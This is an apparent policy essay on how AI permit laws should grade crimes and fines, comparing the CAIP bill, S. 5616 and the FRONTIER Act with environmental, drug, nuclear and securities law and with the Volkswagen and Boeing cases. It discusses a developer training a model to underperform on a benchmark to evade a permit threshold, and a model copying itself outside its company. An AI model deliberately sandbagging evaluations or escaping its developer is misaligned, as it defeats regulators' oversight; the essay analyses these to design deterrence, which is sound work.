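If the law punishes only companies that know their safety claims are false, a company that skips a safety test saves the cost of testing and faces no penalty. Companies also test for their own reasons, such as protecting their models from theft, but those reasons are weakest when a fault would be expensive to fix and would mostly endanger other people.

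The most effective response is to make the test mandatory. Even if managers don't know whether the monitor works, they know whether they ordered the test, and an inspector can ask for the log. If inspectors discover half of all skipped tests, a fine of more than $4.2 million would make skipping more expensive than testing in this example, because the expected fine would exceed $2.1 million (0.5 × $4.2 million). The rule would have to specify how thorough the test must be, or companies would run a very easy one. Such a rule also works only for dangers that the agency has thought of. The agency could require a general search for new kinds of failure, but a company could do this badly without clearly breaking the rule.

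A **recklessness offence** covers companies that receive a warning and choose not to follow it up. In the example, the managers could no longer protect themselves by leaving the memo unanswered, because the memo made them aware of the risk. This improves on an offence limited to knowledge, and it applies even to dangers that no mandatory test covers. But it doesn't cover a company that never receives a warning, and it may lead managers to discourage engineers from writing memos.

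Such discouragement can become evidence. In *SuperValu*, Safeway employees were told in a document not to "put any of this in writing to stores" when they matched a competitor's prices. An AI company that told its engineers to keep doubts about the monitor out of email would give prosecutors similar evidence. If the managers already thought the monitor had probably failed, the instruction might also count as a deliberate action under *Global-Tech*. Quieter discouragement, such as passing over the engineer for promotion, would be much harder to prove.

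The law could include **protection for prompt disclosure**, so that a developer that finds a fault, stops training and tells the agency within two days is not prosecuted for the period before it found the fault. The protection should end if the company resumes training before the agency agrees that the monitor works. It should also exclude faults that the company had already suspected and left alone. Otherwise, managers could ignore a memo for months and then report the problem just before an inspection.

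By itself, this protection would probably not persuade many companies to test. It removes the risk of punishment for what a test reveals, but the company in the example would still expect to pay $2.1 million for testing and repairs. The protection is more useful after a mandatory test, because it gives managers who receive a bad result less reason to hide it.

A company would still escape all three measures if no rule required a test, nobody had raised a doubt and its managers had never thought about the danger. Only negligence or strict liability would then apply. A civil penalty is probably right for most such cases. Criminal negligence would be easier to justify if the company had cut its safety staff so far that nobody was left to notice a problem.

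## How misdemeanours and felonies are divided

A permit law has to set a sentence for each offence, and those sentences can differ widely. Under Section 15 of the 2024 CAIP bill, a knowingly false application would be a felony with a prison term of 10 to 25 years, while a knowingly misleading one would be a misdemeanour with a term of six months to a year.

### The nine offences in the CAIP bill

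Zvi summarised the section as five felonies and four misdemeanours:

| Conduct | Grade |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an emergency order and not taking the steps in one's power to comply | Felony |
| Training after the agency has refused a permit | Felony |
| Knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit | Felony |
| Knowingly making a false statement in an application | Felony |
| Fraudulently claiming to plan safety precautions | Felony |
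| Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | Misdemeanour |
| Recklessly failing to meet a requirement | Misdemeanour |
| Knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application | Misdemeanour |
| Intentionally sabotaging a benchmark score to reduce scrutiny | Misdemeanour |

No offence in the list carries a term of more than one year but less than ten. Suppose a company's March tests found two failures, its April tests found nine, and a manager wants the agency to believe that the tests never found more than two. The manager faces at least ten years for writing "our tests have never found more than two failures", but at most one year for writing "our March tests found two failures" and leaving out April.

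The felony terms are also long by federal standards. Section 1001, the general statute on false statements to federal agencies, sets a maximum of five years for the same false statement. If the bill's ten years is a mandatory minimum, a false application would carry at least twice the maximum sentence under section 1001.

Zvi guessed that prison terms of this length were fine, because the government would have to prove that the accused knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them. He accepted that an engineer who disregarded a permit condition would often not deserve a decade in prison. Jules Robins and a commenter on Zvi's post thought some of the bill's penalties were too weak. Robins complained of "relatively light punishments for some violations that could well be pivotal". Because the bill has no mid-range penalties, it is open to criticism as both too harsh and too lenient.

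The felony of ignoring an emergency order depends on powers set out elsewhere in the bill. The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with the approval of Congress, and then suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier AI work. A company would be guilty only if it failed to comply as far as it was able. For example, a developer that had already published its weights could not recall other people's copies, so it would commit a felony if it left its own download page open, but not merely because those copies stayed in circulation.

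The Center for AI Policy listed criminal liability among the key provisions when it announced the 2024 bill. Its page on the 2025 version lists civil liability reform but does not mention criminal penalties. The page is only a summary, so the omission is weak evidence that the penalties were dropped, but the change of emphasis would fit a system that relies more on private auditors.

### Never applying and ignoring a refusal

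Under the CAIP bill, a company that trains a high-concern model without applying for a permit commits a misdemeanour, while one that applies, is refused and trains it anyway commits a felony. This gives companies a reason not to apply, and Zvi did not like that incentive.

Suppose a company intends to train its model whatever the agency decides, and expects a 40 percent chance of refusal. If it applies, it has a 40 percent chance of becoming liable to at least ten years in prison, an average of at least four years. If it never applies, the longest possible term is one year. On these figures, applying is riskier for the company whenever it puts the chance of refusal above 10 percent. The agency also learns from an application where the data centre is and when the run will start, which makes a conviction more likely.

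There are, however, reasons for the lighter penalty. The misdemeanour covers anyone who uses or improves a frontier model without a permit, which might include an employee or a customer who didn't know the developer needed one. A developer can also be honestly unsure whether it needs a permit, because the bill's high-concern tier includes models "at or very near the frontier" and the developer may not know how good its competitors' unreleased models are. Once it has been refused a permit, it knows that it needs one. Most people would also think worse of a driver who keeps driving after a court has banned him than of one who never took the test.

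A lighter penalty can also give an offender a reason to stop. If training without a permit already carried a 25-year sentence, a company halfway through an illegal run would gain little by halting it and applying for a permit late.

These points justify a light penalty for people who didn't know they needed a permit, but not for a company whose lawyers told it one was required. The bill could instead divide the offence by knowledge. A developer that knows its model requires a permit and trains without one would commit the same felony as one that ignores a refusal, while a customer or a developer that made an honest mistake would face a civil penalty. A developer that stopped and applied before any investigation began could receive a much lower sentence. To prove the felony, the prosecutor would need evidence that the developer knew, such as legal advice or a benchmark score above the bill's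 80 percent trigger, but such evidence would often exist.

The felony may also have a gap. As Zvi summarises it, the offence is training a model after being refused a permit. The bill also has separate permits for hardware, weights and deployment, and releasing a model after a refusal can do at least as much harm as training one. A drafter should make the felony cover all four permits.

### False statements, misleading ones and rigged tests

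The best defence of punishing false applications more severely than misleading ones is that a false statement is easier to identify. Every application leaves something out, and after an accident an ambitious prosecutor could call almost any omission misleading. The one-year maximum sentence for misleading applications limits the harm if a jury accepts that claim too readily.

But the grade of the offence should probably depend on the omission's effect. Leaving out a failed test of a minor feature might deserve a small fine, but leaving out the only experiment in which the model helped novices plan a biological attack could get the applicant a permit that the agency would otherwise have refused, which is about the worst a false statement could do. A better rule would make any material misrepresentation a felony if the applicant intended to mislead the agency, whether with false statements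 or a selection of true ones. Knowing omissions without that intent could remain misdemeanours.

The bill's treatment of rigged tests is harder to defend. Suppose a model would score 85 percent on a listed benchmark, but its developer secretly trains it to give wrong answers until it scores 75. The developer can then truthfully report 75, keep training and avoid the permit system, because the bill requires it to stop only at 80. This is a misdemeanour, though it would have been a felony to measure 85 and write 75 on a form covered by the false-statement rule. Zvi thought the sabotage had to be a felony too, and described it as lying on an application, "maybe worse".

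One argument for leniency is that testing involves many legitimate choices. An engineer may leave out a tool because it is expensive or unreliable, which lowers the score. The threat of a ten-year sentence might make engineers afraid to change a test at all. However, the offence requires intentional sabotage to reduce scrutiny, so an engineer who leaves out a tool to save money has not committed it. Difficulty in proving that purpose is a reason to acquit in doubtful cases, but it doesn't make a proven case less serious.

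The federal Clean Water Act, by contrast, sets the same maximum sentence, two years in prison for a first offence, for knowingly making a false material statement in a permit application and for knowingly tampering with a required monitoring device or method. Someone who dilutes a factory's water samples therefore faces the same maximum term as someone who invents figures in its permit application. An AI permit law could do the same, because the agency would rely on benchmarks roughly as water regulators rely on monitors.

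A certification on the application form can achieve some of the same effect without changing the grades of the offences. If developers have to certify that they made no change intended to lower the reported score, one that rigged the test must also make a false statement, which is a felony under the CAIP bill. Developers would have to submit the certificate with the monthly results of medium-concern systems as well as with full applications, and the false-statement offence would have to cover both.

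### Broken conditions and recklessness

Permit conditions will vary greatly in importance. One might require the developer to keep the weights on offline computers, and another to send the agency a staffing report by the first of each month. Under the CAIP bill as Zvi describes it, a manager who knowingly sends the staffing report a day late has committed a felony.

The rule is less absurd than this example suggests, because an agency often attaches conditions to a permit it would otherwise have refused. If it approves a training run only on condition that the weights stay offline, a developer that puts them online has in effect trained after a refusal and should face a similar penalty. To avoid treating trivial breaches as felonies, the agency could mark in each permit the conditions it considered essential to approval. A knowing breach of one of these would be a felony, and the government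 could punish a breach of any other condition with a civil fine. Developers would also know from the permit which conditions they could go to prison for breaching.

Recklessness raises the opposite problem, because the CAIP misdemeanour covers a wide range of consequences. If a company ignores a warning about its locks, the maximum sentence is one year whether the result is a missed audit deadline or the theft of the weights. A low maximum seems right for the missed deadline, since the managers did not intend to miss it and reasonable people will disagree about how seriously to take many warnings.

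A second grade could cover reckless breaches that have an identifiable serious result, such as stolen weights or a model that copies itself outside the company. The Clean Water Act has a separate crime of knowing endangerment, which carries up to 15 years in prison for committing certain violations while knowing that they put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That wording would rarely fit an AI developer, who will usually think an accident unlikely. A list of results that an investigator can confirm would be more practical, though two equally reckless companies would receive different sentences if a thief happened to target only one of them. Criminal law already lets luck affect sentences elsewhere, for example by punishing dangerous driving more severely when it kills someone.

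### How other laws grade the same conduct

The table gives maximum prison terms unless it shows a range. The Clean Water Act terms are for first offences.

| Law | Going ahead without permission | Going ahead after a refusal or ban | Misleading the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 CAIP bill | 6 months to 1 year | 10 to 25 years | 10 to 25 years if false, 6 months to 1 year if misleading |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Civil fine only | 10 years if knowing | No specific offence |
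| July 2026 FRONTIER Act | No permit required | 10 years if wilful | Civil fine |
| Food and drug statute | 1 year, or 3 with intent to defraud or mislead | The same | Raises the maximum for another breach from 1 year to 3 |
| Atomic Energy Act | 10 years if wilful | 10 years if wilful | 2 years if wilful |
| Clean Water Act | 1 year if negligent, 3 if knowing | The same | 2 years if knowing |

S. 5616, the U.S. Senate bill that would let a federal office prohibit a release, has a worse version of the CAIP bill's weakness. The only crime it creates is knowingly deploying a model that the office has prohibited. Because a first review can begin only after the developer gives notice, a company that never gives notice cannot commit the crime. It could face a civil fine of up to $1 million a day for breaking the notice rule, but nobody would go to prison. Adding the words "or deployed without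 notice" to the criminal provision would close the gap.

The July 2026 FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives, reserves prison for people who wilfully violate an emergency order, or wilfully direct or induce someone else to do so. They could receive up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Wilfulness should be fairly easy to prove in a simple case, because the Secretary of Commerce must serve the developer with an order that describes what it has to stop. It would be harder to prove for a model derived from the banned one. The order would normally cover any later model trained "in substantial part" on the banned model's outputs, and a developer could sincerely argue that 10 percent of the training data was not substantial.

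Under the July bill, false reports would lead only to civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A second rule on misrepresentation covers the reports that the largest developers send to the Commerce Department after each assessment. A developer could break this rule without knowing that information was false or missing, as long as the information was material. The bill also bars licensed verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. A dishonest verifier would risk losing its licence. Prosecutors could still use section 1001 against a developer or verifier that lied to the department.

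The main penalty provision of the food and drug statute, section 333 of title 21, requires much less blame for a conviction. A company that ships an unapproved new drug commits a misdemeanour even if the government cannot prove that anyone knew the drug lacked approval. The offence becomes a felony if the offender intended to defraud or mislead, which appeals courts have held includes misleading the regulator, or if the offender already has a conviction under the statute. Since 2012 the statute has also allowed up to 20 years in prison for knowingly and intentionally adulterating a drug in a way that is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm. A drug company therefore faces a higher grade of offence if it deceived someone or created great danger, and whether it ever applied for approval makes little difference.

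The Atomic Energy Act is the closest precedent for punishing companies that never apply for a permit. Wilfully operating a nuclear reactor without a licence carries up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Wilfully breaking most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety regulations carries up to two years, and this appears to include the rule that information must be complete and accurate. So the Act punishes evading the licensing system more severely than lying within it. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can be unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold, whereas nobody builds a reactor unknowingly. Requiring wilfulness removes most of that difference.

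Different columns of the table matter most for the December 2026 proposals. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, as Hashim and colleagues explain, so its deterrent effect will depend heavily on the penalty for releasing a model without approval. The SAFE AI Act draft and the revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models, so they need strong penalties both for defying a block and for hiding the evidence that would have led to one.

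The CAIP bill, S. 5616 and the July FRONTIER Act all punish open defiance at least as severely as evasion, and usually much more severely. This fits a common view of blame, since a company that ignores a direct order shows contempt for the law, but it fits less well with the economics of deterrence. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders consider both the size of a penalty and the chance of suffering it, which implies that offences need larger penalties when they are harder to detect. Rigging a benchmark or training a model in secret may never be detected, whereas a company that releases a banned model to the public is easy to catch, and a court can order it to stop the same week.

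### Suspension and revocation

Most breaches of a permit law would never reach a criminal court. An agency could instead issue a warning, impose a civil fine, or suspend or revoke the permit. It would not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and it could often act sooner than prosecutors could.

The Atomic Energy Act allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revoke a licence for any material false statement in the application. A federal appeals court ruled in 1978, in a case about a geological fault beneath a planned power station in Virginia, that a company could make such a statement by omission and without intending to deceive. The Food and Drug Administration can similarly withdraw approval of a drug if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. Both regulators can act without accusing anyone of a crime.

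The FDA also uses a sanction that would suit AI well. Under a 1991 policy, if it finds a pattern of untrue data or other serious misconduct, it can stop substantive review of a company's pending applications until the company shows that its data are reliable. An AI agency could do the same to a developer whose test results turned out to be false. The developer could keep selling its existing models if they were safe enough, but it would fall behind competitors until outside experts had checked its records.

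Revoking the permit of a model already in use is harder, because hospitals and businesses may have built it into their work. Under the Atomic Energy Act, if the public needs a power station whose licence the Commission has revoked, the government can take possession and keep it running for a time. Few agencies would want to run an AI model, but a permit law could let customers keep using one for a limited period after revocation while forbidding the developer to train a successor. This would not work for a model that presented an immediate danger. Revocation would also do little if the model's weights were already public.

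An agency might also suspend permits too readily, even to settle arguments about paperwork, because suspension needs less evidence than a prosecution and can cost a company far more than a fine. A company should be able to get a prompt hearing, and a suspension for false information should end once the company has corrected the information and the agency has decided that the permit would still have been justified.

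### Would the fines exceed the gain?

A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if the expected fine is larger than the profit from breaking the rule:

chance of paying × daily fine × number of days > profit from the violation

A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, about what a leading one now earns, takes in $137 million a day. A fine of $1 million would be 0.7 percent of that daily revenue, and a fine of $10 million would be 7.3 percent.

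Now suppose it releases a new model 90 days before the agency would have approved it. The model brings in an extra $14 million a day, roughly 10 percent of revenue, and half of that is profit. The company gains $7 million a day, or $630 million over the 90 days. The expected fines are:

| Maximum daily fine | If the company is certain to pay | If it has a 20 percent chance of paying |
|---|---|---|
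| $1 million | $90 million | $18 million |
| $10 million | $900 million | $180 million |

Only the $10 million fine exceeds the gain, and only if the chance of paying it in full is above 70 percent. Such a chance might be realistic for a public release, which the agency can hardly miss. But both figures are maximums, and a court could set a much lower amount after years of litigation. The chance of detecting secret training could easily be 20 percent or less. At 20 percent, the daily fine would have to reach $35 million to remove the same profit (0.2 × $35 million × 90 = $630 million).

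None of the American bills described here would impose such a fine. The July FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $10 million a day for violating an emergency order and $1 million a day for most other violations. S. 5616 also sets a maximum of $1 million a day. MeriTalk reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act includes "steep penalties" for developers who do not comply. That bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day and does not specify a maximum, so a court could go higher. The July bill would charge a large developer $10,000 a day for operating without a current registration statement or for putting false information in one. A full year of that penalty would total $3.65 million, which is less than the example company earns in 40 minutes.

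The July bill counts each day of a continuing breach of an emergency order as a separate violation for civil penalties, but does not say so for criminal fines. A company could owe $300 million in civil penalties for a 30-day breach, while the bill's criminal fine might be only $1 million. General federal sentencing law could raise the criminal fine to twice the gain from the offence. Even that deters a company only if it thinks conviction is more likely than not, because at a lower probability the expected fine is smaller than the gain.

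A flat fine might not deter a small laboratory. The July bill defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company just above that revenue threshold would lose three years of revenue after five days of $10 million fines. Once it had no money left, a longer violation would cost it nothing more. If it believed its next model would make it worth $20 billion, it might risk the fines. Fines that rise with turnover, like those in the European Union's AI Act, help deter very large companies but would do little to deter a laboratory with no sales.

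Suspension changes the calculation much more. If 40 percent of the example company's revenue depends on one model, suspending that model for 30 days would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, more than the $10 million fine could add up to in 90 days. Some of the loss would fall on customers who had done nothing wrong. Civil lawsuits add another cost, and the 2024 CAIP bill would make them easier to win. As Zvi describes it, developers would face strict liability and possibly punitive damages, and could not defend themselves by saying nobody had foreseen the model's misbehaviour. But those lawsuits depend on someone having suffered harm, so they would not penalise a company that lied to get a permit but happened to harm nobody.

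The calculation also leaves out reputation, the company's relationship with its regulator and its employees' consciences. Many companies obey rules they could profitably break. The calculation matters most for a company already inclined to cheat.

### Does prison make people less honest?

The argument for prison follows partly from these figures. If no realistic fine exceeds the gain from a secret training run, a company may treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Shareholders pay it, while the manager who approved the run may have received a bonus for finishing early. A prison sentence would fall on the manager personally. The threat of prison also applies to founders whose laboratory can't afford a large fine. Finally, a criminal law lets investigators seek search warrants and lets prosecutors offer a junior employee leniency for evidence against whoever gave the order.

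The threat of prison might even protect honest staff. An engineer under pressure to sign a false test report can reply that signing would be a crime, which is a better answer than that it might cost the company 0.7 percent of a day's revenue.

However, a safety regulator depends on people telling it about their mistakes. If an engineer thinks a frank incident report might become evidence against her, she may leave out her doubts or ask a lawyer to rewrite it. Managers may stop asking safety staff for written opinions. Those who run the tests and sign the results would be among the people most exposed to prosecution, so a company could find it harder to fill the jobs that matter most for safety. Some researchers would prefer to work on less regulated systems, or abroad.

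Aviation regulators have tried to reduce this fear since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule can report it confidentially to a programme run by NASA. If the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, subject to conditions such as a clean record over the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than a million reports, which suggests that a regulator can get people to report mistakes candidly while keeping severe penalties for deliberate wrongdoing. However, pilots have a personal interest in safe aircraft, and an AI engineer may feel less of a personal stake in preventing a remote risk.

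Under the CAIP bill, fear of prison would probably discourage candour more than necessary. An honest engineer has little to fear from an offence that requires an intent to mislead, but more to fear from one that covers any knowing breach of any condition and may carry a minimum of ten years. Zvi expected that only people who deserved prison would worry about it. That seems optimistic, because people who read "10 to 25 years" in a statute may not study the definition of the offence as closely as he did.

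Research on deterrence gives some reason to prefer shorter sentences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary crime, and executives may calculate more carefully than ordinary offenders. But a 2014 review of corporate crime by Sally Simpson and colleagues found little evidence that punishment alone has much effect on companies, and more promising results where regulators combined it with inspections and other measures.

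If this applies to AI, raising a maximum sentence from 10 years to 25 would add little, and putting the same political effort into inspectors and protected records would do more. A felony with a maximum of about five years and no minimum would still let a judge imprison a manager who deliberately rigged a test. It would also match section 1001, so prosecutors would have less reason to choose between the two laws based on the sentence they wanted.

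## Who is charged, and what happened in other industries

Under a permit law, companies would pay most of the fines, but only people can go to prison. A prosecutor who can prove that an application was false must decide whether to charge the company, the employee who wrote the false sentence, the executive who approved it, or all of them. The choice depends partly on how the law attributes one person's knowledge to a company and partly on whom prosecutors can realistically convict.

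### How a company commits a crime

American companies have been criminally responsible for their employees' offences since a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railway. A company is guilty if an employee commits an offence within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee doesn't have to be senior, and a written policy against the conduct is generally no defence. But the government must normally find at least one employee who satisfied every element of the offence, including the mental state, according to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026).

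Suppose a developer's policy manager writes in a permit application that no test has shown the model helping novices make a pathogen. An engineer on another team knows of a test in which it did, but has never seen the application. The manager has made a false statement without knowing it was false, and the engineer had no part in making it. Nyquist and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which one employee certifies that there is no conflict of interest while another knows of one. They conclude that the company may not be criminally liable.

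*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that managers could exploit this rule by dividing up the work so that no employee ever knows enough to be guilty. Knowledge can also be divided innocently, since a developer worried about theft has good reason to restrict who sees its test results.

### Can a company know what no employee knows?

The leading case concerns a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with a single bundle of cash totalling more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

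The trial judge told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies, but McDonough and the two head tellers on trial with it were not convicted. The First Circuit upheld the bank's convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a company that divides information among its staff.

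The offence required wilfulness as well as knowledge. The judge allowed jurors to find wilfulness if one employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence of both. One teller testified that a head teller had deliberately skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker, and an internal memo had explained that several transactions in one day could add up to a reportable one.

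Nyquist and colleagues read the decision narrowly, arguing that the bank's intent came from that head teller and that the ordinary rule would therefore have produced the same result. This reading is a little hard to reconcile with her acquittal, and the appeals court also said that jurors could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. But later courts have given prosecutors little support for a broader reading. After a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in 2010, prosecutors told a grand jury that it could charge Pacific Gas and Electric on the basis of all its employees' actions. The judge let the charges stand, but instructed the trial jury to find wilfulness only if a particular employee had acted wilfully.

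The Justice Department has also lost interest in the theory. In December 2025, two senior officials said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. Nyquist and colleagues note that the department left room for exceptions, and that courts dislike companies that deliberately keep employees from sharing what they know.

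A permit law should therefore not depend on adding up what different employees knew to convict a developer of a felony. In the case of the policy manager and the engineer, a civil penalty would work better. Congress could make the developer liable if its own records contradicted the application, whatever any single employee knew. It could also require the developer to name someone who must collect the results from every team before the company applies. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticises the law for applying one doctrine of knowledge to all corporations, although knowledge works differently in companies of different sizes and industries. That criticism applies strongly to a developer whose AI systems read most of its test logs. If no human has opened a log, no employee knows what it contains, so the civil rule should refer to the records.

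### Officers who did not take part

An employee who commits a crime for an employer is personally guilty too, and so is a manager who orders it or knowingly helps. An officer who did none of these things is usually not criminally liable, though food and drug law is the main exception.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. The following year FDA inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and when they returned in March 1972 they still found contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", but the jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

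In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he knew about the violation. An officer can present evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, and the government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power.

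Park was only fined $250, but judges can also send officers to prison under this doctrine. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs gave salmonella to an estimated 56,000 people. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. A divided Eighth Circuit appeals court upheld the prison terms in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016).

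The majority described the DeCosters as negligent. The two men had eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice. In Iowa, the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010, even though positive tests of the hens and barns were becoming more frequent. The case therefore does not show that a court would imprison an executive who had taken every reasonable precaution.

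Congress could use the Park doctrine for some AI permit offences. A chief executive can make sure that someone checks a safety monitor every week, just as Park could have made sure that someone kept rats out of a warehouse. The doctrine fits false statements less well, because most of the blame for a lie depends on what the speaker knew. An executive convicted of lying would look dishonest even if a subordinate had deceived her. It would be fairer to limit the doctrine to failures of supervision and make them misdemeanours. The law should state executives' liability expressly, as the Clean Water Act does by including "any responsible corporate officer" among those it can punish.

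### A signed safety statement

Lawmakers can also require executives to personally certify their company's reports. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 906 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that each periodic financial report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's condition in all material respects. The criminal penalties, now in the U.S. Code's *Securities and commodities fraud* provisions, have two tiers. An officer who certifies a report knowing it doesn't meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

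The statute doesn't define the difference between the two tiers, and both require the officer to know that the report falls short. If "wilfully" has its usual criminal meaning, the higher tier also requires the officer to know that signing is illegal. But a finance chief who signs accounts she knows are false almost certainly knows that too. An AI permit law would do better with a lower tier for executives who sign without making reasonable checks and a higher tier for those who know the statement is false.

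An executive who signs a false certification can still be acquitted. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried on a Sarbanes-Oxley certification charge. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, and some testified against him, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy on every count. His signature showed that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors also had to prove that he knew they were false.

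California came close to requiring a similar signature from AI developers. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans. Until August of that year, it also required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Opponents warned that founders could go to jail for failing to foresee what a model might do. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, but he removed the perjury clause, leaving a signed statement and civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

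Wiener was mostly right about the law. Perjury in California requires a person to wilfully state something material that they know is false. But another section of the state's penal code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An executive who flatly certified that a model posed no unreasonable risk might have had reason to worry, and a lawyer would have advised her to add "to the best of my knowledge". Perjury also generally does not cover answers that are true but misleading, a weakness that Samuel Bronston's case exposed.

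A better statement would cover facts that the executive can check before signing. She could certify that the application lists every test of the named capabilities, that its figures match the logs, that the version tested is the one the company wants to release, and that she knows of no other fact that makes the application misleading. She would probably first ask each team leader to sign a similar statement about that team's tests, as finance chiefs often do for company accounts. These internal statements would gather what each team knows. They could also shift blame to people with less power, so the law should not let an executive rely on a subordinate's signature when she has reason to doubt it.

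### Volkswagen

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a new model in the United States. Volkswagen's applications included a signed statement that the emission controls would not, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", create an unreasonable risk. The statement was made on behalf of the whole group, so it did not establish that the signer had consulted the engineers.

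According to an account Volkswagen later agreed with the Justice Department, its engineers realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet strict new American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell. They wrote software that recognised the standard driving pattern of an emissions test and kept the car within the limits during the test. On the road, the car sometimes emitted nitrogen oxides at 35 times the permitted level. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

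The cars went on sale in 2008. In 2012 engineers suspected that the software was damaging exhaust systems. When they explained this to two supervisors, both told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then made the software better at cheating by having it check whether the steering wheel was turning, which does not happen on a test bench. Volkswagen presented the update to regulators and customers as an improvement to the cars.

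Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Their results, made public in March 2014, showed that two of the three vehicles tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. For more than a year afterwards, Volkswagen staff gave regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults. California approved some new Audi diesels in March 2015, relying on false answers. Regulators eventually threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions, an employee told California officials that the cars controlled emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted the cheating two weeks later. About 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, though the company recovered many of them.

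Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*). It agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion in civil payments, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). The total was $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of the 590,000 affected cars, more than the price of a new Jetta. Volkswagen also accepted three years of probation and an outside monitor. It stopped selling the affected diesels in America but continued to sell petrol cars there.

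American prosecutors could not bring most of the people they charged to trial, because Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Two men pleaded guilty and went to prison. James Liang, an engineer who cooperated with prosecutors, was sentenced to 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager whom the FBI arrested in Miami, was sentenced to seven years.

German courts have taken much longer. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, a former head of diesel engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and another engineer two years and seven months. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's management board, received a suspended sentence (Leggett, 2025, *Jail time for ex-VW managers over 'dieselgate' scandal*). During the trial, the defendants accused one another and the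 former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. heise's *Emissions fraud* reports that they considered themselves scapegoats. Winterkorn denies wrongdoing. His trial began in 2024 but stopped within weeks, after he had an accident.

dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reports that the last of the Braunschweig trials, of six former managers and employees, began only in November 2026. Volkswagen has had difficulty recovering money from its former managers. It settled its claims against Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, for €4.1 million, although MOZ's *Dieselskandal* (2026) puts the damage attributed to him at about €300 million. In October a German appeals court ruled the shareholders' approval of that settlement invalid.

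### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA officials who decide how much training pilots need believed it worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing had extended it to low speeds. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots learned of this change in November 2016 and concealed it from those officials. The officials therefore left MCAS out of their report on training, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. Requiring simulator training would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt.

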